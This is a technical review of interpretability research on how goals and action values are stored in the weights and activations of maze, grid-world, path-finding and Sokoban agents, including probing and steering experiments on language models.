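A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found eleven with positive activations where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these eleven channels with ones recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. They also set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part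 of the maze.

The network stores the cheese's position redundantly. The researchers measured control over the network as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target. On small mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself gave more control than either edit, so the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that the researchers didn't find. With this kind of redundancy, someone who disables one copy of a variable and sees no change can wrongly conclude that the network wasn't using the variable.

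The team's earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, described such edits as changing the network's "runtime goals". But channel 55 could just as well be the agent's record of where the cheese is. A hungry person who is persuaded that the fridge has moved will walk to a different room without wanting anything new. Two of the team's other results fit this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, often much as if the network could not see it. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, whereas turning up a goal variable might have.

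In the first toy agent described earlier, one activation marked that coal was present and a fixed weight made it attractive. The maze agent may work the same way, with the cheese's position in the activations and its attraction in the weights. Mini and colleagues did not find an activation that marks whether the mouse is currently pursuing the cheese or the corner. So the experiment retargets the agent through its activations, but it doesn't clearly count against goals in the weights.

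Work on other maze agents has the same ambiguity. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) trained probes to detect cheese at one particular square, and they were almost perfect on the output of the first layer, where the network has barely processed the image. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found something closer to a goal variable. Its agent had no channels specialised for particular targets, but adding the same amount to every activation in a channel could completely redirect the agent. A uniform addition can't indicate that an object has moved, so this looks more like a change of priorities. However, activations in the regions of interest also became more positive as the agent collected objects, so the edit might have worked by imitating a state in which earlier targets were gone.

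### A language model in a grid world

Language models usually receive their goal in the prompt, so the goal must enter the activations in some form. It is still unclear whether the model uses it to evaluate actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance.

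In grids with a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the weights store a preference that conflicts with the stated goal, though the prompt's explanation of how keys open doors may also have contributed to this behaviour.

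To recover the model's representation of the grid, they gave a probe the activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and had it predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7 percent of cells and a linear probe for 39.1 percent. The paper interprets this gap as evidence that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But a linear probe with these inputs can't recover the map, whatever the activations contain, because it adds a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates and can't multiply the two. It can only divide the grid into a few straight-edged regions, one for each kind of cell, and the activations can only shift the boundaries, so it can't represent scattered walls. Since this failure comes from the probe's design, null results from linear probes should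 be read with caution.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model acts on the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. They suggest that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be so, but at every grid size, more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid than on the decoded map. A wrong move also has a fair chance of being optimal on a slightly different map.

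To try to change the model's chosen action, the researchers moved the agent or the goal, recorded the new activations and copied them into the original run one layer at a time, testing three layers. The action never changed in 456 attempts. It did change when they copied all layers at once, whether at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the answer. But that replaces the whole computation at those points, so it reveals little about where the model evaluates its moves.

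### Neurons that predict success

On these grids, the distance to the goal determines the best achievable value of a state. Arghal and colleagues' probes predicted that distance only to within about three steps on average. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that a small group of neurons in language models carries an estimate of value. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then kept only the neurons to which the probe gave the largest weights. Fewer than 1 percent of a layer's neurons predicted success about as well as the whole layer.

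Before the model has written anything, the value neurons predict with modest accuracy whether it will solve a problem. Xu and colleagues measure this accuracy as the probability that a problem the model will solve ranks above one it will fail, so guessing would score 0.5. The value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Predicting from the length of the question averaged 0.62, and for one of the models it was more accurate than the neurons on both benchmarks.

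Xu and colleagues ablated value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model by setting the top 1 percent in a single layer to zero. Across the four layers they tried, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent. Removing random neurons barely changed accuracy. Removing one layer's value neurons also had little effect on the model's recall of facts, which suggests that the damage was specific to reasoning. But a small disturbance has more room to grow in a long chain of working than in a short factual answer. Xu and colleagues present the evidence as preliminary, and warn that their value neurons overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, so zeroing them could do general damage.

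Even taken at face value, these neurons estimate only V(s), the chance that the current attempt succeeds, and don't rank the available actions or compare goals. Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success, and used them to choose among four candidate next steps. This raised average accuracy on the maths problems to 72.3 percent, from 66.1 percent with a random choice. However, the researchers' search procedure compared the steps, rather than the model itself.

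### Action values that don't settle the action

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for the values of individual actions in GPT-OSS-20B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They used two tasks. In Grid, the model could see only the four neighbouring cells of a 5-by-5 grid, though the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. WebShop was a simulated online shop that rewarded the model according to how well its purchase matched an instruction. The models often went back and forth between the same places. The smaller Qwen model did so in 81.2 percent of its Grid runs and reached the goal in 12.64 percent.

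In Grid, Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They trained a linear probe on the last activation of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each of several product clicks and averaged the final rewards. They then used a probe to predict which of two products had the higher average. As simple baselines, they used Manhattan distance (the number of steps, ignoring obstacles) for Grid and the overlap between a product's wording and the instruction for WebShop.

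The Grid probe identified the best move in nearly every state, including states where a known obstacle required a detour. The WebShop probe was right for around 80 percent of pairs. The models still often chose badly. In Grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2 to 58.3 percent of states, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in 0.1 to 1.8 percent. In WebShop, the corresponding figures were 39.8 to 43.9 percent and 8.3 to 12.7 percent. Luo and colleagues call this "value-policy dissociation" and conclude that the models can represent which action is better without reliably acting on it.

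### Why pushing along the probe's direction did little

If the activations contain the values but the model fails to use them, strengthening them might help. Luo and colleagues first shifted the activations along their probe's direction, just far enough to change its output by a chosen amount, but the models' preferences hardly changed.

A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v is the value of an action and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the prompt. A probe can recover v exactly as h₁ − h₂. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to h₁ and subtracts 0.5 from h₂. If the next layer scores the action by h₁ + h₂, the two changes cancel and the score stays the same. But when v itself rises by 1, h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ doesn't change, so the score rises by 1. The probe's direction measures v because it subtracts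 n, but the activations move in a different direction when v changes.

Luo and colleagues therefore tried to learn the second direction. Their method, natural value transport, collects pairs of cases that differ in value by Δv and in activations by Δh. It then finds the matrix B that best predicts one from the other:

$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

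The $w_i$ set how much each pair counts, and the last term keeps B from growing too large. To change the values by δv, the experimenter adds Bδv to the activations. In the two-neuron example with many pairs and a small λ, this method would change h₁ and leave h₂ nearly unchanged.

These edits shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently, mainly in later layers. Part of the difference was due to the size of the edits. When Luo and colleagues enlarged the probe edits to match, those also worked at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern across the two tasks. Random directions of the same size, and versions of B with the learned pattern scrambled, did not reproduce the effect consistently either. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used another method to find features because earlier work had similar trouble intervening on those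 found by linear probes.

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick the better action at each decision and used transport to push the model towards it. Results improved for every model on both tasks.

| Task and measure | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.68 |
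| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, mean reward | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, mean reward | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 |

The Grid results come from 100 maps, so GPT-OSS-20B's gain is six maps. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the highest-scoring valid move, which may explain some of the improvement.

It's also unclear what information the transport edits carry. For Grid, each training pair consisted of the same prompt with one cell marked as an obstacle or as free. The difference in activations must include information about that cell as well as any change in value. Edits that push the model away from a move may therefore work by signalling an obstacle, much as editing channel 55 may have changed where the mouse network represented the cheese. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt in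 this way may change more than value information.

### Whether the probe works out the value itself

Similarly, the model may store only a map and a goal, which the probe learned to turn into values. The probe was trained on the correct answers for 1,200 maps, whereas the model got no training on the task. Luo and colleagues could also decode the map from the same activations, getting all 25 cells right in 72 to 80 percent of states. For this they used a linear probe with separate outputs for each cell, and it worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose map Arghal's linear probe could not recover.

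A linear probe couldn't compute all of that by itself. An obstacle to the right matters only if the route to the goal goes that way, and a weighted sum of separate facts about cells can't express that condition. The activations must already combine some of these facts. But a probe with thousands of activations to draw on could still assemble a good ranking from many partial features, such as "blocked on the side where the goal is". Luo and colleagues' success on detours shows that the probe takes obstacles into account, but it would also do so if it were working from a map. They could also predict the distance to the goal from every free cell, including cells that the model had no immediate need to evaluate. The model might compute distances everywhere, or the probe might build them from the map for whichever cells the researchers choose.

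The lopsided Grid figures don't resolve this. The probe was nearly always right on Grid, so almost every mistake the model made had to fall in the "probe right, model wrong" column. The same would happen with a probe that had learned to solve the grid by itself.

Arghal and colleagues tried to rule out a similar problem when they decoded the model's next ten moves. They reasoned that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, a larger one should do better. A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat a two-layer one, but with only 3,000 training runs, the larger decoder may have overfitted. A more direct control would be to train the same probe on the map, position and goal in the prompt, without any language model. Bush made that kind of comparison, but Luo and colleagues did not. If Bush had compared his probes only with a crude rule of thumb, he would probably have reported goals in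 the Craftax agent's activations.

His failed steering, however, looks less conclusive after Luo's experiments. He steered along the vectors of his probes, and in the language models that kind of edit did little even where another direction in the same activations changed their choices. A better test would compare moments when the Craftax agent has the same observation but a different history, and goes on to gather coal in one case and hunt a cow in the other. The average difference in activations between the two cases would give a direction that the current observation can't explain. If steering along it at every layer still failed to redirect the agent, there would be much better reason to look for the goal in the weights.

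## Path-finding transformers whose weights score the next step for each target

The probing experiments on language models left it unclear whether a model computes the value of each move or only supplies facts from which a probe can work it out. Small transformers that find paths through a graph are easier to interpret, because researchers can read approximate scores for each step directly from the weights. In *ALPINE* (Autoregressive Learning for Planning In NEtworks), Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to write a path from a source node to a target node in a graph of numbered nodes joined by one-way edges.

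### The task and the simplified model

A training example lists the source, the target and then the path. The path 1→2→4 becomes the sequence 1, 4, 1, 2, 4, followed by an end marker, and the model learns to predict each item from the ones before it. At test time it receives a new pair of source and target and has to output any valid path between them. Unlike the language models in the grid experiments, whose prompts described their surroundings, these models never receive the graph, so any information they have about its edges must be in their weights.

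A transformer layer has an attention part, which copies information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. To analyse training mathematically, Wang and colleagues cut the network down to one layer with a single attention head. They fixed the head's attention on the target, replaced the feed-forward part with a single matrix, and removed normalisation and information about position. With current node i and target t, the score of each possible next node k is then

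$$z_k = W^M[i,k] + W^V[t,k], \qquad P(k \mid i,t) = \text{softmax}(z)_k$$

The feed-forward matrix $W^M$ supplies a row of numbers for the current node i, and the attention part's matrix $W^V$ supplies a row for the target t. Ideally, $W^M$ would record adjacency, with a high entry wherever there is an edge from i to k, and $W^V$ would record reachability, with a high entry wherever k can reach t. A node with high entries in both rows would then be a correct next step.

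Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can find a valid path between every connected pair of nodes in any graph, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes that the embedding size (how many numbers the transformer uses to represent each item) is slightly larger than the number of nodes. It also sets the weights by hand, and training might not find them.

### An example with six nodes

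Take a graph with the edges 1→2→4→6 and 1→3→5. Suppose the training paths are 1→2→4, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6, that every entry the model learns from them equals 5, and that all other entries are 0. At node 1, the model gives these scores:

| Target | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

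When the target is 4, node 2 gets 5 for the edge from node 1 and another 5 for having appeared on a path to 4, which gives it a probability of about 99 percent. When the target is 5, node 3 has the highest score by the same margin.

The two matrices can also combine evidence from different training paths. In a larger graph, the edge 1→2 might appear only in paths to other targets, and node 2 might lead to node 4 only in paths that start elsewhere. The model would still choose node 2 when going from 1 to 4.

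The model fails when the target is node 6. Nodes 2, 3, 4 and 6 tie as the next step, each with a probability just under 25 percent. Node 3 leads the wrong way, and node 1 has no edge to 4 or 6. If the model picks node 2 by chance, it will almost certainly finish the path, because node 4 then scores 10. The weights contain every edge on the route, but the model has no step that combines them to determine that node 2 leads to node 6.

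If 4→6 had been the only training path to 6, node 4 would have scored 0 at node 1, leaving a three-way tie. The source of a path comes first, so the model never has to predict it as a next node, and $W^V$ doesn't record that the source leads to the target.

### How training fills the two matrices

Let $N_{i,t,k}$ be the number of times in the training data that k comes next when the current node is i and the target is t, and let $N_{i,t}$ be the total over all k. The training loss ℓ changes with an entry of $W^V$ as follows:

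$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^V[t,k]} = \sum_i N_{i,t}\,P(k \mid i,t) \;-\; \sum_i N_{i,t,k}$$

The first sum is how often the model predicts that k comes next on paths to t, and the second is how often it does. Gradient descent lowers the entry when the model predicts k too often and raises it when the model predicts k too rarely. If k never comes next on a path to t, the second sum is zero and the entry keeps falling. If k sometimes does, the entry can't fall indefinitely, because the model would eventually predict k too rarely. The same argument applies to $W^M$, with the sums taken over targets.

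In the example, node 2 leads to 6, but it never comes next on a training path to 6, so training pushes $W^V[6,2]$ down, just as it does for node 3, which doesn't lead to 6. Longer training on the same paths wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues point out that learning the missing connection would increase the training loss, since the loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data.

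They tested this by training on three sets of paths from the same ten-node graph: only single edges, those edges plus a fifth of the longer paths, and every path. $W^M$ matched the graph's edges in all three cases, while $W^V$ matched the reachability observed in each training set.

### The target is in the activations and its scores are in the weights

The target is part of the input, and attention copies it into the activations that determine the scores. The copied target is a goal variable, as in the shared scorer described earlier. The weights store a row of scores for each possible target. Replacing the copied target 4 with 5 would make the model go from node 1 to node 3 instead of node 2. Swapping rows 4 and 5 of $W^V$ would have the same effect, without changing the stored information about edges. Both predictions follow from the formula, but the evidence in *ALPINE* comes from reading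 the weights rather than from edits like these.

Like the shared scorer's weights, $W^V$ fits Bush's definition of goal weights. The entries of an ideal $W^V$ can also reasonably be called values. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and no discounting, the optimal value of node k is 1 if k can reach the target and 0 if it can't. The network also uses the same row wherever it currently is, which a collection of separate reflexes would not do. But the matrix that training produces mostly records which nodes have appeared on the way to each target. It contains no explicit estimate of distance, and in the example a long route could score as well as a short one. The simplified model also can't infer a consequence it hasn't seen, even when it has learned every edge involved, as its failure to get from 1 to 6 shows.

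### Weights and accuracy in trained models

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with an embedding size of 120, on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer, one-head models, attention went almost entirely to the target, especially when the model was accurate. To recover the two matrices, they passed each node's embedding through the relevant weights and recorded its contribution to the scores. This method assumes that the feed-forward part's output is the sum of separate responses to the current node and the target. The assumption held fairly well. The average cosine similarity between the real output and the sum was between 0.87 and 0.93, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

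With 100 nodes, the large entries in the recovered $W^M$ corresponded exactly to the real edges. The match was looser on bigger graphs, where 120 numbers per node aren't enough to reproduce an arbitrary table of edges. In $W^V$, node pairs whose connection had appeared in training had higher average weights than unconnected pairs. Pairs that were connected but hadn't appeared that way in training had almost the same average weight as unconnected pairs.

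Later measurements complicate that last result. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, recovered $W^V$ from one-layer models with three architectures on five sizes of graph. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the weights for unseen connections were closer to those for seen connections than to those for unconnected pairs. The weights therefore hold some information about reachability that no training path showed directly. Real models may be able to generalise because they build all their scores from shared embeddings, whereas the simplified model has a separate parameter for every pair.

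Wang and colleagues sorted test pairs by degree to measure how unseen connections affect accuracy. A pair has degree 0 if the training data contained a path from the source itself to the target, and degree 1 if they contained such a path only from a neighbour of the source. Each higher degree requires chaining one more edge. In the example, going from 1 to 6 has degree 2. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 100-node graphs in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*. Their one-layer model found a valid path for 92.6 percent of degree-0 pairs and 86.6 percent of degree-1 pairs, but only 63.8 percent at degree 2 and 30.8 percent at degree 3 or above.

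The theory predicts the decline, but 63.8 percent is well above the 25 percent chance of a correct first step in the example. Luck may explain part of the difference, since several of a node's neighbours may lead to the target. The partial knowledge of unseen connections that Feng and colleagues found may explain some of the rest.

*ALPINE* also tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The 73 possible arrangements of four blocks are the graph's nodes, and the legal moves are its edges. Models reached nearly 100 percent accuracy, and the recovered $W^M$ matched the legal moves almost perfectly. None of the test pairs had degree 2 or above, so the experiment did not test chaining.

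### Training the model to predict two nodes ahead

Zhong and colleagues tried to supply the missing connections by training their model to predict the node after next as well as the next node. For the second prediction, the model multiplied its next-node scores by an additional matrix, $W^T$, called the transfer matrix. Since an edge also joins these two nodes, $W^T$ tends to encode which nodes are adjacent. At test time the model still predicts one node at a time.

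To see how this helps, suppose training also includes a second route, 7→8→4→6, where the node two steps after 7 is 4. Suppose too that $W^T$ has learned that both 2 and 8 have edges to 4. If the model gives node 4 too low a probability, the two-step loss raises the scores of both 2 and 8 as next nodes when the target is 6. This increases the missing entry, $W^V[6,2]$, but it also increases $W^M[7,2]$, even though there is no edge from 7 to 2.

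The simplified model's weights showed both effects on a 100-node graph, with $W^T$ fixed to the true edges. In $W^V$, the average weight was 0.63 for connections seen in training, 0.34 for entries the model should learn from the two-step loss, and −0.01 for the rest. In $W^M$, true edges averaged 1.90 and the predicted false edges averaged 0.16. The benefit to reachability was therefore much larger than the damage to adjacency.

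Zhong and colleagues improved the method by giving the transfer step the true next node during training and by replacing the matrix with a small transformer. The table shows the average percentage of valid paths across 100-node graphs.

| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two nodes, using Meta's earlier design | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
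| Two nodes, with the true next node and a six-layer transfer step | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

Even the best of these models failed on more than half of the hardest pairs. Predicting two nodes can also lower accuracy if the embedding is too small. On 300-node graphs with an embedding size of 120, basic two-node training lowered degree-2 accuracy from the 56.2 percent of next-node training to 50.1 percent. With an embedding size of 320, it raised accuracy slightly, from 55.9 to 57.5 percent.

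### Reinforcement learning can produce real action values

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues studied what happens when a path-finding model learns from rewards after supervised training. They analysed methods including Q-learning, which adjusts each step's score towards the immediate reward plus the best score available for the next step. The model received 1 for reaching the target and lost 1 whenever it moved between two nodes not joined by an edge.

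Under these rewards, they proved that the simplified transformer can be stable only when its scores are

$$z_k = A[i,k] + R[t,k] - 1$$

Here A[i,k] is 1 if there is an edge from i to k, and R[t,k] is 1 if k can reach t. Both are 0 otherwise. In the six-node graph, when the start is node 1 and the target is node 6, node 2 now scores 1 and no other node scores above 0.

Unlike the logits of the supervised model, these scores estimate returns. Moving to node 2 allows the model to reach 6 legally and collect the reward of 1. Moving to node 3 is also legal, but the best continuation from there is an illegal jump to 6, whose penalty cancels the reward, so the value of node 3 is 0. Q-learning can also pass values backwards, from 4 to 2 and then to 1, so it doesn't need a complete example of the route from 1 to 6. But the proof assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current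 node and next node, which takes a lot of computation on a large graph.

The same theorem shows why reading one matrix alone can be misleading. Adding a constant to all of $W^M$'s entries for next node k and subtracting it from all of $W^V$'s entries for k leaves every score unchanged. A low $W^V[6,2]$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model scores node 2 poorly as a step toward node 6. Comparing it with the entries for node 2 under other targets is safer, because they share the same constant.

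In experiments with one-layer models on 100-node graphs, Q-learning with these rewards was much more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient. But when the model was rewarded only for a fully valid path, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero. According to the theory, without rewards for individual steps, the scores of different next nodes become equal and no longer reflect the graph's structure.

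Policy gradient has a different problem, which is that it can leave two equally good steps with very different logits. Wang and colleagues showed that, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, it amounts to supervised training on the correct paths that the model generates itself. Exploration helps by finding paths missing from the original data, but as training continues, the model concentrates on fewer of them, until it produces only one path for each pair. An actor-critic agent's logits may likewise understate how good an action is because the agent settled on another equally good action.

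### Why adding scores cannot detect an invalid step

The additive formula is enough to choose a next node but not to check whether the last move was legal. Feng and colleagues trained transformers to output an abort token after moving between nodes with no edge. Suppose the abort decision used a score f(p) + g(i), where p is the previous node and i is the current one. In the six-node graph, 1→2 and 3→5 are edges, while 1→5 and 3→2 are not. But

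$$[f(1)+g(2)] + [f(3)+g(5)] = [f(1)+g(5)] + [f(3)+g(2)]$$

If both edges scored above some threshold and both non-edges scored below it, the left side would have to be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of f and g. The abort token has this problem because it is a single output that has to depend on a combination of two inputs. Choosing a next node avoids it because each candidate has its own output, and $W^M$ has a separate entry for every pair of current and next nodes.

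A feed-forward part with relu neurons can make this check. Feng and colleagues' construction has one neuron for each node v, which computes

$$\text{relu}(\mathbf{1}[i=v] + A[p,v] - 1)$$

The neuron is active only if v is the current node and an edge leads to v from the previous node. When active, the neuron suppresses the abort token.

Models trained on 300-node graphs also relied on attention to the previous node and on the feed-forward part. After an illegal move to a node that could still reach the target, they gave the abort token a probability of 98.7 percent. Blocking attention to the previous node reduced this to 0.8 percent, and removing the feed-forward output reduced it to zero. Changing only the previous node, so that the last move became legal, reduced it to 0.1 percent. The researchers also trained an additive model on the same labels and gave it access to the previous node.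 After illegal moves, it gave the abort token an average probability of 56.6 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for the trained transformer.

This detector checks whether moves follow the graph's rules, not whether they make progress towards a goal. But when the current node couldn't reach the target, the models still aborted with an average probability of 0.72 after the last move had been made legal. That response depends on the goal, but the models could have learned it as a simple association, without looking ahead to discover that no route exists, because correct training paths never pass through dead ends.

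### Deeper models

The evidence from the weights comes from one-layer transformers. The results are also not fully independent, because Siwei Wang and Wei Chen are authors of all four papers. In *ALPINE*, models with up to six layers and six heads had the same difficulty with high-degree pairs, and additional layers improved overall accuracy slightly at most. Zhong and colleagues likewise found only marginal gains from adding layers or heads to the main model. A deeper network has more steps in which to chain edges together, but next-node training apparently did not make these models do so reliably.

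The similar failures are consistent with deeper models using the same kind of lookup, but they don't establish it. A six-layer model could store information about edges across several layers, or compute something different that also fails on long chains. Testing this would require recovering the scores for each target from a deeper model and editing them to see whether its route changes.

The evidence from the largest model in this line of work, the pretrained language model Qwen3-0.6B, is only behavioural. Feng and colleagues taught it to abort after illegal moves in Blocksworld with eight or nine blocks, and restarted it whenever it aborted. It produced valid plans 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for a model trained only on correct plans. Much of that gain came from longer training, because its advantage over a model trained for the same number of updates was 6.8 percentage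 points.

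## A Sokoban agent whose convolution kernels hold part of the evaluation

The path-finding transformers could store a table of scores in their weights because each one worked on a single graph. An agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban faces a new map every time, so it has to work out its routes while it runs. Researchers have analyzed the weights of one such agent in enough detail to describe how it builds a route, abandons a blocked one and chooses between two competing routes. The information this agent uses to evaluate moves is partly in its activations and partly in its weights.

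### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, loses 0.1 for every step and gains 10 for finishing the level.

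Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network, DRC(3,3), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). DRC stands for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, and the numbers mean that the network has three layers, which run three times per move. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure, but Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan. For instance, it coped with unfamiliar layouts, and it solved more levels when they showed it the opening position several times before letting it move.

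Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy of the agent with 1.29 million weights. Giving it six "thinking steps", extra steps of computation before its first move, raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. The agent also creates thinking time by moving in circles. It often does this early in a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. About 75 percent of these early circles disappear when the experimenters supply six thinking steps at the start.

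Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that lines up with the board. The channels keep their values between runs and between moves, so the network has a memory. They influence one another through convolution kernels, which are 3-by-3 blocks of weights. To update a square in one channel, the network multiplies the nine activations in the 3-by-3 area centered on that square in another channel by the kernel's nine weights and adds the results. It uses the same kernel at every square, so a rule stored in a kernel applies across the whole board.

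Leaving out a memory term that matters less, a layer computes its channels h as

$$o = \tanh(W_{oe} * e + W_{oh_1} * h_{below} + W_{oh_2} * h_{prev} + b_o), \qquad h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

Here e is the encoded picture of the board, $h_{below}$ comes from the layer below, and $h_{prev}$ comes from the same layer's previous run. The star means sliding a kernel across the grid, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids square by square. The network computes i and j from the same three inputs, each with its own kernels, and μ is a constant. The approximation omits some memory, and freezing that memory at its average lowers performance by about 21 percent.

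### Intended moves in the path channels

The most detailed account of this network is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59 of them, the path channels, hold moves the agent intends to make. In a "box-right" channel, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Of the path channels, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent itself and 29 mix several directions. The other 37 channels mark targets and other objects, hold the next action or have no clear meaning.

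Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover up to about fifty. If a box must go right across a square now and another must go down from it later, the short-term channel for "right" suppresses the one for "down". A long-term channel stores the later push until the first is over.

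The network then converts the box paths into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so a kernel copies the box-down path into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square. Four "grid next action" channels pick out the move on the agent's square. Four "pooled next action" channels spread that move over the whole board, and the output layers use it to produce the logits.

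### How the kernels build a path

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The solution is to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. The network first activates the box-right channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target. A kernel then spreads each activation to the neighbouring squares.

| Box-right activation | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
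|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both halves of this process are visible in the real weights. The encoder, which turns the picture of the board into e, is linear, so the researchers could combine its two layers and a channel's input kernel into a single 9-by-9 kernel that acts directly on the picture. In the box channels, these kernels make a box activate squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activate squares on the side a box would come from.

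The kernels between path channels spread the activation. A forward kernel for "right" passes activation one square to the right, because that is where a push to the right takes a box. A backward kernel passes it to the left, from the target towards the box. These weights therefore encode where a push takes a box. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

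Spreading would also extend the example's path onto square 6 and beyond. In the network, target channels and the encoder cancel this extra spread by adding negative numbers at the ends of a path.

#### Pruning and choosing

Walls also produce negative activations, and the kernels that lengthen a path pass these back along it. If a path ends against a wall whose activation is −3, and we count only what arrives from the square ahead, the last square of the path falls from 1 to −2, the one before it from 1 to −1 and the one before that from 1 to 0. The path is erased from its blocked end and an alternative can replace it, much like backtracking in a conventional search program.

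In one 20-by-20 level, the network extended a path backward from the target, first up and then, after a turn, into a wall. Negative activation from the wall weakened the path as far back as an earlier junction, where another branch grew and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the blocked path survived and the network tried to route the box through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for cases where a path square lost more than half its activation after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to negative activations that serve other purposes, such as competition between directions.

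That competition determines which way a box goes when two paths start from the same square. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and subtracts from the channels for other directions, so a channel with a small lead quickly suppresses the others. To test this "winner-takes-all" mechanism, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Normally one path suppressed the other within two steps. After they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active. This is direct evidence that the choice depends on those weights, though it comes from a single level.

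### Testing the stored moves

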